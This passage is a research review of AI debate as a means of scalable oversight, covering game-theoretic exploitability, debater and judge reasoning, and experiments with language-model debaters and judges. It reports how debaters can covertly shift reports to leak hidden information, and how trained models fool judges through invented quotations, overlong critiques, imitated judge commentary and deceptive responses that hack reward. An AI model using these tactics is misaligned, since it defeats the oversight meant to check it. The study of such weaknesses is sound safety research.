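A correct verdict does not determine which arguments the debaters use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance was to blame, even though the judge did not ask about the cause. If many arguments win, the debater can pick one that also serves another purpose. The equilibria of a gadget game presented a similar problem, since they were equally good in that game but not outside it. If a debater values this other purpose as well as winning, the game is no longer zero-sum unless the opponent has an exactly opposite interest in that purpose.

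Holland and colleagues analyse the version of doubly efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. She shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. If the shift $\Delta$ is less than $1/(16D)$, where $D$ is about $150K$, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it would be with accurate reports. But over $T$ rounds, the information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, until it reaches a fixed share of the total. The proof assumes that the outcome of each step is reasonably uncertain.

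With $K=1$, the largest shift this result allows is about 0.04 percentage points, and $\Delta^2T$ would reach 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that this particular method would be slow. Choosing which evidence to present, as in the bridge example, could convey much more in a single statement. Holland and colleagues also measure only what the transcript reveals, not whether a judge would notice it or change their mind.

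As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge the average error over the last $W$ rounds as well as individual reports. This catches a steady shift of at least $1/(D\sqrt W)$, so a window of 256 rounds would catch a shift of $1/(16D)$. Alice would then win at most one debate in 150 if she used that shift, and at least three fifths if she were honest. Catching a shift half as large would take a window four times as long and more work for the judge.

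## Whether a debater's reasoning works like search

A language model can write out its thoughts before it speaks in a debate, much as a poker program can search before it bets. The argument that reasoning does the same work as search has four premises:

1. A trained debater is a blueprint for the whole debate.
2. When the debater reasons, it examines how the debate might continue.
3. Examining continuations leads it to more convincing statements.
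4. More convincing statements bring its play closer to equilibrium.

If all four are true, more reasoning during a debate could make up for imperfect training.

### From poker to reasoning models

Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Sandholm and later joined OpenAI, has connected search in games to reasoning in language models. In a February 2023 interview with Imbue, an AI company, he observed that researchers were scaling up the training of language models while the computation used at inference stayed fixed. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) notes that poker researchers competed for years by building bigger models, but Libratus beat professionals with the help of search, and AlphaGo Zero was superhuman only when it searched. He then presents reasoning models as an equally general way for language models to use more computation at inference time. OpenAI's o1 reasoned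 for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and a model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours.

This argument seems to apply well to debate. In a debate with no hidden information, a debater can look ahead without needing gadget games. Training that rewards wins should also reward any reasoning that anticipates the opponent's replies, so a model could learn to search without anyone programming it to.

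But Brown's examples show that extra computation improves performance, which supports the third premise at most. They don't show whether the fourth is true. His poker evidence includes a chart from the paper showing that unsafe solving made one blueprint much more exploitable.

The first premise is true in a formal sense, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible statement after every transcript. However, a poker blueprint approximates an equilibrium of its game, while many debate experiments use ordinary models instructed to argue for a side. Reasoning models also lack a separate blueprint for the reasoning to refine, because training shapes their reasoning and final statements together. Having such a model reason for longer than it did in training is more like giving ReBeL a deeper search than it trained with, which invalidates ReBeL's proof.

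The second premise is doubtful as a general claim. A chain of thought may consider the opponent's likely reply, but it may also check a date or polish a sentence. The rules of Go supply every legal move, so the hard part is seeing where each one leads. A debater may instead have trouble finding the move at all, such as the one calculation that refutes a false claim. They can look for that calculation by working on the question, without thinking about the rest of the debate.

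Gains from extra computation also don't show that a model is looking ahead. In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and gives its most common answer, without examining possible continuations. Brown reports that this raised the score of Minerva, a language model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, although the method stops improving before 100 samples.

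### What each method computes

Whether extra computation moves a debater towards equilibrium depends on what the debater computes. Suppose a debater has two drafts of its next statement, one bold and one careful. The table shows the debater's chance of winning with each draft, depending on how the opponent replies.

| Draft | Against the usual reply | Against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80% | 30% |
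| Careful | 60% | 60% |

If the debater doesn't reason further, it picks each of its two drafts half the time. It then wins 70% of debates against an opponent who gives the usual reply, and 45% against one who always finds the best reply. It could guarantee a 60% win rate by always choosing the careful draft, so its exploitability is 15 percentage points.

With *best-of-N sampling*, the debater writes $N$ drafts and submits the one that a simulated judge scores highest. If the judge scores each draft against the opponent's usual reply, a debater with many samples will almost always submit the bold draft. This raises its win rate against the usual opponent to 80%, but doubles its exploitability to 30 points. The debater has computed a best response to one judge and one assumed opponent. This resembles unsafe solving, except that the risky assumption is about the opponent's next move instead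 of earlier ones, so it can do harm even when no information is hidden.

Tree search would also sample the opponent's replies and score each draft against the most damaging one. This approximates minimax, and here it selects the careful draft. But it can only consider replies it has sampled. If the model produces the best reply to the bold draft once in 100 attempts, a pool of 50 replies will miss it about 60% of the time, and the search will again choose the bold draft. An opponent trained to find that reply may give it every time. Minimax over single statements is also the wrong calculation when debaters speak simultaneously.

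Some methods do compute an equilibrium, but of a different game. In *The Consensus Game* (2023), Jacob and colleagues have a language model play two roles. A generator is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a short list. A discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both score when the guess is right. They could score just as well by agreeing to treat wrong answers as right ones, so the method keeps both roles close to the model's original beliefs. The equilibrium makes the model's answers more consistent with its own judgements of them. It offers no protection against an opponent, because both players in this game have the same goal.

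An unconstrained chain of thought could carry out any of these calculations, or none of them. Unless someone controls or inspects what the debater computes, the amount of reasoning is weak evidence of which calculation, if any, the debater performed.

### Choosing among drafts

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested best-of-N sampling in debates about science-fiction stories. Two debaters read a story and argued about a question on it, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The judge saw only their arguments and labels showing which quotations came from the story. Both debaters spoke at once in each of three rounds. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers sampled several versions of each speech, and a model that could not see the story picked the one it rated most likely to convince the judge.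 The research group Arcadia Alignment pointed out in 2026 that this selection used a placeholder for one debater's turn, so it did not look for the opponent's strongest reply.

In a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models, each model was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. This advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. With 16 drafts per speech, the best debaters led a model judge to the right answer 75.6% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of nearly 200 Elo points for the honest side. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time.

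The same optimization had the opposite effect in *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. More drafts helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and the judge became less accurate. With 16 drafts, model judges were right only 54% of the time. In these experiments, then, extra drafts favoured honesty only when an opponent could reply.

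The experiment provides limited evidence about inference-time computation for two reasons. The choice of language model predicted a debater's persuasiveness better than the optimization did, so the overall trend partly reflects differences between stronger and weaker models. The judge also could not read the story, which made true quotations very valuable. More drafts may have helped honest debaters find better quotations without improving the exchange of arguments.

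*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) supports this second concern. It compared debaters of different strength without changing how long they reasoned. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the answer had to come from a text, but made little difference on *closed* tasks, which had no such text.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to win, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The judge did about as well (75% versus 77%) when it read two speeches by debaters who had not seen each other's arguments. It was also as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for explicit refutation, as after two-turn debates. A preliminary report on the project from NYU's Alignment Research Group, which included debaters that sampled different numbers of drafts, also found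 that more skilful debaters led to more accurate verdicts. But it found the same pattern in baselines without the distinctive features of debate. If debaters barely respond to each other, a debater has little to gain from predicting a response.

### A search tree of arguments

Arcadia Alignment built an explicit game tree for debates about programming problems, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. A proposer gives a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and in some debates the proposer then rebuts the critique. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in debates with a rebuttal, 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each complete debate's score was the probability the judge assigned to the solution being correct.

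From this tree, the researchers could calculate what would happen if a player chose the best of any number of drafts. If a pool of $N$ drafts is ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), choosing the best of $n$ random draws selects the draft of rank $r$ with probability

$$P_n(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above $r$, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below $r$. With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the top draft has an 18% chance of being selected, and the selected draft has a 65% chance of being among the top five.

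The calculation then works backwards, as in minimax. For each solution, the critic favours critiques that lower the judge's score. The solution's value is its average score against this critic, and the proposer favours solutions with high values. With very large numbers of draws, the result approaches

$$\max_a\min_c J(a,c)$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$. The proposer therefore ends up with the sampled solution that best survives its worst sampled critique.

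When the proposer optimized against the judge with no critic present, it won more often on the programming problems but gave fewer correct solutions. In game terms the search worked, because it raised the proposer's payoff, but it did so by finding solutions that looked better to the judge than they were. On the grid puzzles, the same optimization raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic largely fixed the problem in programming. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

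Letting the critic choose among its drafts made almost no difference to average accuracy. Most of the benefit came from having an ordinary critic. A short follow-up to the study compared averaging the judge's scores over several critiques with selecting the most damaging critique. Averaging helped a lot, and selecting added little beyond that, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Averaging over ordinary critiques is a more accurate way of responding to the usual critic, so most of the measured gain resembles the best response to an assumed opponent, and only a small part resembles minimax.

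That null result is uncertain. The main tests used only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet usually failed them. The estimates also become noisier as a player chooses from more drafts, because the result then depends on fewer of those drafts. Arcadia Alignment could not tell whether optimizing the critic helped, hurt or made no difference. Optimizing the critic may matter more on harder questions, or against a proposer that has optimized enough to fool an ordinary critic.

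On individual questions the effect was sometimes large. One programming problem asks for the average number of steps a marker takes to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of $M$ points each, if it starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbour at every step. One proposer used the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$, which is wrong but fits the example in the problem. A weak critic tried $N=2$ and $M=1$, where the formula gives 6. The critic also calculated 6, called the match an accident and moved on, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A strong critic tried the same numbers, calculated 4 and said this refuted the formula, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

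Both critics got the calculation wrong. The marker reaches one end after one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other, so the correct answer is 5. The strong critic had found a counterexample but gave the wrong answer for it. Selecting critiques by the judge's score rewarded a confident refutation, which in this case happened to argue for the correct side. On another question, where even the strongest critic could not find a counterexample, optimizing the critic lowered accuracy.

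Sonnet argued with its reasoning turned off to reduce cost, so these results are about search over finished statements. The researchers noticed that a critic that could not think first would raise several supposed flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one, giving the judge reason to distrust it. Private reasoning would let a critic discard its mistakes before speaking, which would make it a better debater even if it never examined the opponent's replies.

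A further test compared debate with extra thinking by letting proposers think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal together. Debate still produced more correct solutions to the programming problems and puzzles, while extra thinking did better on the proofs. Reasoning and debate's search over arguments both helped, but neither could replace the other on every task.

Explicit search is also expensive. The full tree required about 52,500 statements per question and cost roughly $500. Another layer with 20 drafts per branch would multiply the cost by about 20. Monte Carlo tree search could explore such a tree selectively, but the researchers chose not to use it because each player's strategy would then affect which branches the search explored, so they could no longer vary one player's optimization after sampling the tree.

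### When debaters choose their own positions

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako let debaters argue for their own solutions, whereas in the story debates one side always had to lie. In one version, two models each proposed a solution, and in another, one model proposed a solution and a second examined it. The judge, a weaker model, could accept or reject each participant, so both could win or both could lose.

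Without extra drafts, debate usually did worse than consultancy. The judge was especially likely to err when both solutions were wrong. In one set of programming debates, it gave the right verdict in these cases only 11% of the time, compared with 62% in consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

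They then had each debater write four versions of every speech and submit the one with the highest score. The proposed solutions stayed the same, so any change in verdicts came from the speeches. On grid puzzles with a single proposer, GPT-5-mini as the debater and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the judge's accuracy changed as follows:

| Format | One draft per speech | Best of four drafts |
|---|---|---|
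| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% |

With extra drafts, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 14.7 percentage points in debate but barely changed in consultancy. The drafts therefore seem to have helped critics expose wrong solutions more than they helped proposers defend them. This agrees with the pattern Khan and colleagues found, here on a task where the judge could see everything. But this was the only one of 16 comparisons in which debate beat consultancy, and it was on the harder task. On the programming problems with a single proposer, four drafts helped consultancy about 2 points more than debate. In most conditions, the judge also did at least as well with only the solutions and no speeches.

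A later study with stronger models was more favourable to debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. The judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three pairs and not significantly different for the other two.

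On the programming problems, for the pair where debate helped, adding a critic helped more than adding a second independent consultant, so more computation alone did not explain the gains. The successful pairs were those in which the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked the critic's claims. All the debater models, including those in the unsuccessful pairs, were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability was not enough to make a debate informative. This explanation fits the data, but with only five pairs it remains a hypothesis.

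When the study removed every speech after the proposer's solution and the critic's opening, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same for the three successful pairs. A debater that looked several replies ahead would have found almost no reason to change its first move. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals mattered on two of its three tasks, so this may depend on the models and the format. Still, searching deeper, which helped so much in chess and Go, seems to help much less in these short debates.

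### Win rates and exploitability

These experiments all report win rates, ratings or accuracy, but none reports exploitability. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which evolves debate strategies and evaluates them by win rate and judge accuracy, does not report it either. Khan and colleagues had each debater argue both sides, which corrects for questions where one answer is easier to defend but does not measure how the debater would do against an opponent designed to beat it.

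The third premise has some support, since optimized speeches won more debates and sometimes led to more accurate verdicts. The fourth premise remains untested. Kubíček and colleagues mention language models as an example of successful test-time reasoning, but their theorems about exploitability apply only to games, under the conditions described earlier.

To test the fourth premise, researchers could fix a debater and its reasoning budget, train an opponent to beat it, and repeat this with larger budgets. The opponent's winnings would give a lower bound on exploitability, as they did for KataGo. Researchers would have to train a new opponent from scratch for each budget, because an attack that beats a debater with a small budget may fail against one with a larger budget even if another attack would succeed. The test would also need debates with opposed payoffs, which Elasky and Nakasako's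 experiments did not have.

Arcadia Alignment's tree would allow a check that takes less computation in the version without rebuttals. The tree already includes the judge's score for each solution after the most damaging of the 50 critiques. Averaging these scores, weighted by how often the proposer picks each solution, would estimate the proposer's expected score against a strong critic. If more optimization raised the proposer's usual win rate but lowered this average, the extra computation would have made the proposer easier to beat. The estimate would be optimistic, since a critic might find a more damaging critique outside the sample.

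## Whether a judge's reasoning works like search

The verdict determines the debaters' payoffs, so if reasoning before deciding leads a judge to favour different arguments, it changes the game, whereas a debater's reasoning before speaking may change only its own strategy.

Suppose Alice gives a true or a false answer and Bob replies with a short or a detailed objection. The table shows Alice's chance of winning with a judge who decides quickly and with one who reasons first.

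| Alice's answer | Quick judge, short objection | Quick judge, detailed objection | Careful judge, short objection | Careful judge, detailed objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 55% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| False | 65% | 60% | 45% | 20% |

With the quick judge, Bob's best reply is always the detailed objection. Alice then wins 50% of debates when her answer is true and 60% when it is false, so in equilibrium she lies. With the careful judge, Bob's best replies limit her to winning 55% of debates when she tells the truth and 20% when she lies, so in equilibrium she is honest.

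If Alice always lies, her exploitability is zero with the quick judge and 35 percentage points with the careful one, even though her strategy is the same. A poker program searches to lower its own exploitability, whereas the judge's reasoning here raises a dishonest debater's exploitability, which is what a designer would want. Reasoning could also move the equilibrium toward dishonesty, for example if it led the judge to accept a sophisticated false argument that a quick judge would have ignored.

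### Rule, leader or reacting player

A blueprint is a player's strategy, so a judge can refine one only if the judge is a player.

In most debate protocols, the judge is a fixed rule that turns transcripts into payoffs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained two debaters, Alice and Bob, with a judge model that was sampled eight times per debate and never updated. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Giving such a judge more time to reason puts the debaters in a new game, where their old strategies may be poor. It does not refine a blueprint strategy, as subgame solving does.

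A judge who wants accurate verdicts can instead act as a leader and commit to a rule before the debaters choose their strategies. *Prover-verifier games* model this role with a prover, which argues for an answer, and a verifier, which decides whether to accept it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) shows that if the verifier commits first, the equilibrium is *complete* (the prover can convince the verifier of any correct answer) and *sound* (no prover can convince it of a wrong one). *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a similar result for a game with one helpful prover and one that argues for wrong answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends this result to systems that translate a finished solution into a form the verifier can check.

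These proofs assume that at least one available rule lets the verifier avoid all errors. A leader who wants accuracy will choose such a rule, but the theorems don't show how well a judge will do if every available rule leads to some mistakes. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) covers two provers, but unlike debaters, they share a goal.

The judge can also be a player who chooses a verdict after reading the transcript, without having committed to anything beforehand. A simple game with one debater, Alice, shows why commitment matters. Alice earns 0 for honesty, 1 for a lie that the judge doesn't check and −3 for a lie that the judge checks. The judge loses 1 for each unchecked lie and 0.2 for each check.

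If the judge commits to checking slightly more than a quarter of answers, lying earns Alice less than honesty, so she never lies and the judge loses about 0.05 per debate. Without commitment, this is not an equilibrium, because the judge has no reason to spend effort checking a debater who is always honest. In the equilibrium without commitment, Alice lies a fifth of the time and the judge still checks a quarter of answers, but the judge's average loss is 0.2, about four times as much.

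A judge who commits first can refine a blueprint, because the judge's rule is a strategy for every possible transcript. But the judge has to evaluate each refinement by how the debaters will respond once they expect it. A judge who decided in each debate whether checking was worthwhile would see that Alice had been honest and stop checking, and she would then start to lie. Safe search for a player who commits first is designed to prevent this mistake.

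A judge who reacts to the debaters without committing to a strategy in advance can also refine its strategy, but this resembles unsafe subgame solving. If 90% of arguments with detailed calculations have been correct in the past, the judge's best response may be to accept them all. This works only as long as dishonest debaters don't start adding calculations. The human overseer in Overman and Bayati's game also acts without prior commitment, but that game is cooperative, unlike a debate.

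### When some debates get less thought

Reasoning takes time, so a judge may reason carefully in only some debates. Suppose the judge in the first example reasons carefully in a randomly chosen share $c$ of debates, and the debaters cannot tell which. For small $c$, Bob's best reply is still the detailed objection. Alice then wins with probability $0.5+0.1c$ if she tells the truth and $0.6-0.4c$ if she lies, so she is more likely to win by telling the truth once $c$ exceeds one fifth.

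Now suppose the judge reasons carefully only about long answers, which make up half of all debates in training. Alice can win 60% of the time with a short false answer, but only 55% with a long true one. In equilibrium she always gives short false answers, so the judge never reasons carefully. Reasoning carefully in half of debates would have been more than enough to deter false answers if the judge had chosen those debates unpredictably.

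Debaters may be able to influence a model judge in this way because the length of its reasoning depends on what it reads. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, Alice gave a solution and no critic replied. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so the cause must lie in Alice's solutions, which increasingly included commentary that imitated a judge or a critic. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the shorter evaluations caused the judge's errors.

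In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of her answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts gave 77.3% accuracy. With the critic present, the judge kept checking solutions step by step.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues limited the judge's reasoning directly by turning off its chain of thought and restricting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then became less reliable during training, even with a critic. Letting Alice rebut the critique brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge. More debate can therefore partly replace a judge's own reasoning.

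However, the critic also learned to exploit the limited judge, often by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Even the normal judge was vulnerable when critiques had no word limit. Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, so the main experiments limited him to between 50 and 150 words.

A critic can also lead a judge to do less checking. Elasky and colleagues studied five pairs of debater and judge, and used the judges' responses to measure how often a judge who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself. For the three pairs in which debate improved verdicts, this rate was at least 88% with or without a critic. In the other two pairs, it fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for one judge and from 67% to 53% for the other. These judges tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing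 it.

### Accuracy and resistance to manipulation

Reasoning usually makes a model judge more accurate on ordinary cases. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the large model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge that scored responses to user requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and trained some of them on its written reasoning too. The table shows how closely judges built from one 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the reference, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

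| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Liu and colleagues then trained other language models to earn high scores from the small judges. This resembles training an attacker against a fixed Go program, since the model searches for a best response to the judge. Models trained against judges that did not reason eventually earned close to the maximum score from those judges, while the reference judge rated them lower and lower. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. When models were trained against judges with high reasoning effort, the reference judge's scores kept rising.

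Agreement on ordinary responses does not explain the difference. One 14-billion-parameter judge did not reason but received scoring guidelines that the reference judge wrote for each request. Its agreement was 89.7, slightly higher than the best reasoning judge's, but models still learned to exploit it. A judge's accuracy on ordinary cases, like a poker program's match results, is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent looking for weaknesses.

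The rising reference scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the models trained against reasoning judges had learned to deceive judges instead of giving better answers. The same responses deceived the much larger reference judge, and some scored highly with GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. The models' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which suggests that the deceptive responses were hard for the models to find. As with KataGo, extra computation seems to have defeated the easy attacks but not a harder one. These experiments had no critic to point out the deception.

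The content of the reasoning mattered too. Some judges learned to reason only from rewards for matching the reference scores, without seeing the reference judge's reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 86.0 for agreement, the same as the medium-effort judge in the table, but models exploited it much as they exploited judges that did not reason.

### Human and model judges

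*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested how debate affects judges who already have an opinion. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, and judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The human judges were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

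The table shows results for humans and for models given no instructions about what to believe. The last column gives the probability, corrected for multiple tests, of a change at least this large if debate had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
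| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate helped humans more than it helped any of these models, but the humans also had more room to improve. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, and all of them except Gemma were still much more accurate than the humans after the debate. Consultancy did not improve human accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

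Carro and colleagues also told the models to hold a general belief that was false half the time. This put their accuracy before the debate close to 50%, which makes the comparison with humans fairer. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. Some models did correct their judgements, so the study's title is too broad. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate mostly reinforced the assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Carro and colleagues told the models both to argue from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

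The study did not vary how long each judge reasoned, but it did test using more computation by adding judges. With majority voting, human accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs reached 53.8% with three voters and 56.3% with seven, a difference that was not significant. When three copies had to discuss the question until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which voting cannot remove. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from different models. These judges also received different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the gain.

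### How much a judge has to read

A judge may not need to reason for long if the debaters can do most of the reasoning in the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and transcript a judge has to read to decide correctly. They suppose that a circuit of $m$ logic gates, each a simple operation on one or two bits, could compute the verdict from the full debate. The judge doesn't have to run this circuit. Much as in doubly efficient debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate.

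The judge has to read the gate's location, its output and its two inputs. With $m$ gates, the location takes $\log_2 m$ bits and the other three values take one bit each, so the judge reads at most $\log_2 m+3$ bits, or about 23 for a million gates. This works for every problem that ordinary debate can settle with an efficient judge, and the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

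The method is also close to the best possible. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one after seeing the previous one, can look at fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge needs to read at least 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give about 20 as the practical figure, but the method would take about 43 if the circuit had as many gates as the square of the question's length. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read would reduce the number by at most a few.

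The theorem assumes that the judge is a fixed rule with no randomness and that both debaters know its circuit. Nobody can write down such a circuit for a human judge. It is possible in principle for a language model, but if a verdict took $10^{16}$ gates, Alice would have to write out $10^{16}$ values so that the judge could read 56 bits. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments could still defeat an honest debater in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computation, judges whose workings are unknown, and tests on real language models as open problems.

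The much larger minimum that Li and colleagues proved is compatible with this result because the two results assume different things about the judge. Debaters who know the judge's circuit can work out every verdict themselves and argue about a single gate, whereas in Li and colleagues' setting the only way to learn what a human would decide is to ask.

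## What a safety guarantee for reasoning in debates would have to say

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires that training bring the debaters close to an equilibrium in which both are honest, and that debaters with realistic computing power can reach that equilibrium. If the debaters later reason longer than they did in training, they may move away from it. A guarantee for reasoning would limit this risk, as safe subgame solving does for a poker program.

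Let $\sigma$ be a trained debater that answers without reasoning, and $\sigma'$ the same debater when it reasons before every statement. Let $W_x(\sigma,\tau)$ be the probability that $\sigma$ beats opponent $\tau$ in a debate on question $x$, and let $p(x)$ be how often that question comes up. The guarantee is

$$\min_\tau\sum_x p(x)\,W_x(\sigma',\tau)\;\ge\;\min_\tau\sum_x p(x)\,W_x(\sigma,\tau)$$

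Each side of the inequality is the debater's average win rate against the opponent most likely to beat it. Since reasoning doesn't change the value of the game, the inequality is equivalent to $\text{exp}(\sigma')\le\text{exp}(\sigma)$.

Because the guarantee averages over questions, it would still hold if reasoning raised the worst-case win rate from 50% to 70% on easy questions and lowered it from 50% to 40% on an equal number of hard ones. A developer who cares most about the hard questions would want the inequality to hold for each question separately.

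Reasoning is partly random, so $\sigma'$ gives each statement its total probability over all the lines of thought that could lead to it. If the reasoning depends on earlier debates or on how much time the computer has, there is no single $\sigma'$. The guarantee then has to compare whole programs over many debates, as Šustr and colleagues' definition of soundness does.

### Two lemmas

This made-up example uses the payoffs of Coin Toss. Alice has defended a theorem using two lemmas. One of them is flawed, each is equally likely to be the flawed one, and only Alice knows which. She can withdraw her proof or keep defending it. Withdrawing gives her a payoff of 0.5 if Lemma 1 is flawed, because she can still prove a weaker theorem, and −0.5 if Lemma 2 is flawed.

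If Alice continues, Bob can challenge one lemma or concede. Alice loses 1 point if he challenges the flawed lemma and gains 1 otherwise. Bob's payoffs are the opposite of hers.

In training, Alice pressed on three quarters of the time when Lemma 1 was flawed and half the time when Lemma 2 was. Bob learned to challenge Lemma 1 half the time and Lemma 2 a quarter of the time, and to concede the remaining quarter. Now Bob reasons before he speaks. He works out from Alice's habits that when she presses on, Lemma 1 is flawed with probability 3/5, so he challenges Lemma 1 every time.

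| Bob's plan | Alice presses on, Lemma 1 flawed | Alice presses on, Lemma 2 flawed | Alice's average if she plays her best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always challenge Lemma 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Challenge each half the time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If Alice notices, she will withdraw when Lemma 1 is flawed and continue when Lemma 2 is. Bob's mistake was to assume that Alice would keep her old habits. A reader of his chain of thought might find nothing wrong with it, since he applied the rules of probability correctly.

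The opt-out from resolving fixes this problem. Bob starts by treating the two lemmas as equally likely to be flawed. He then imagines an Alice who can either continue or opt out and take what she would have earned by continuing against the trained Bob, which is 0 if Lemma 1 is flawed and 0.5 if Lemma 2 is. Always challenging Lemma 1 is no longer a solution, because this Alice would opt out when Lemma 1 was flawed and continue when Lemma 2 was, earning 1. Challenging each lemma half the time is a solution, and it halves Bob's exploitability. The opt-out exists only in Bob's calculation, so the real Alice can't use it.

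To do this calculation, Bob needs a list of what Alice might know, the odds of each possibility, and how much each is worth to her. The safety theorem assumes he has all three and makes several other assumptions that are harder to meet in a real debate.

### Opposed payoffs

Debate was zero-sum in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, but it is not if the judge can penalize both debaters. Suppose both lose points when a debate runs long. Bob might then reason his way to a statement that lowers Alice's best payoff by 0.1 and his own payoff by 0.3, and limits on Alice's payoff would not rule it out.

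Bob could instead replace Alice's payoffs in the gadget game with the negative of his own. The proof then covers his worst case, whatever Alice wants. But this substitution makes him very cautious, because he has to prepare for the possibility that Alice would hurt herself to hurt him.

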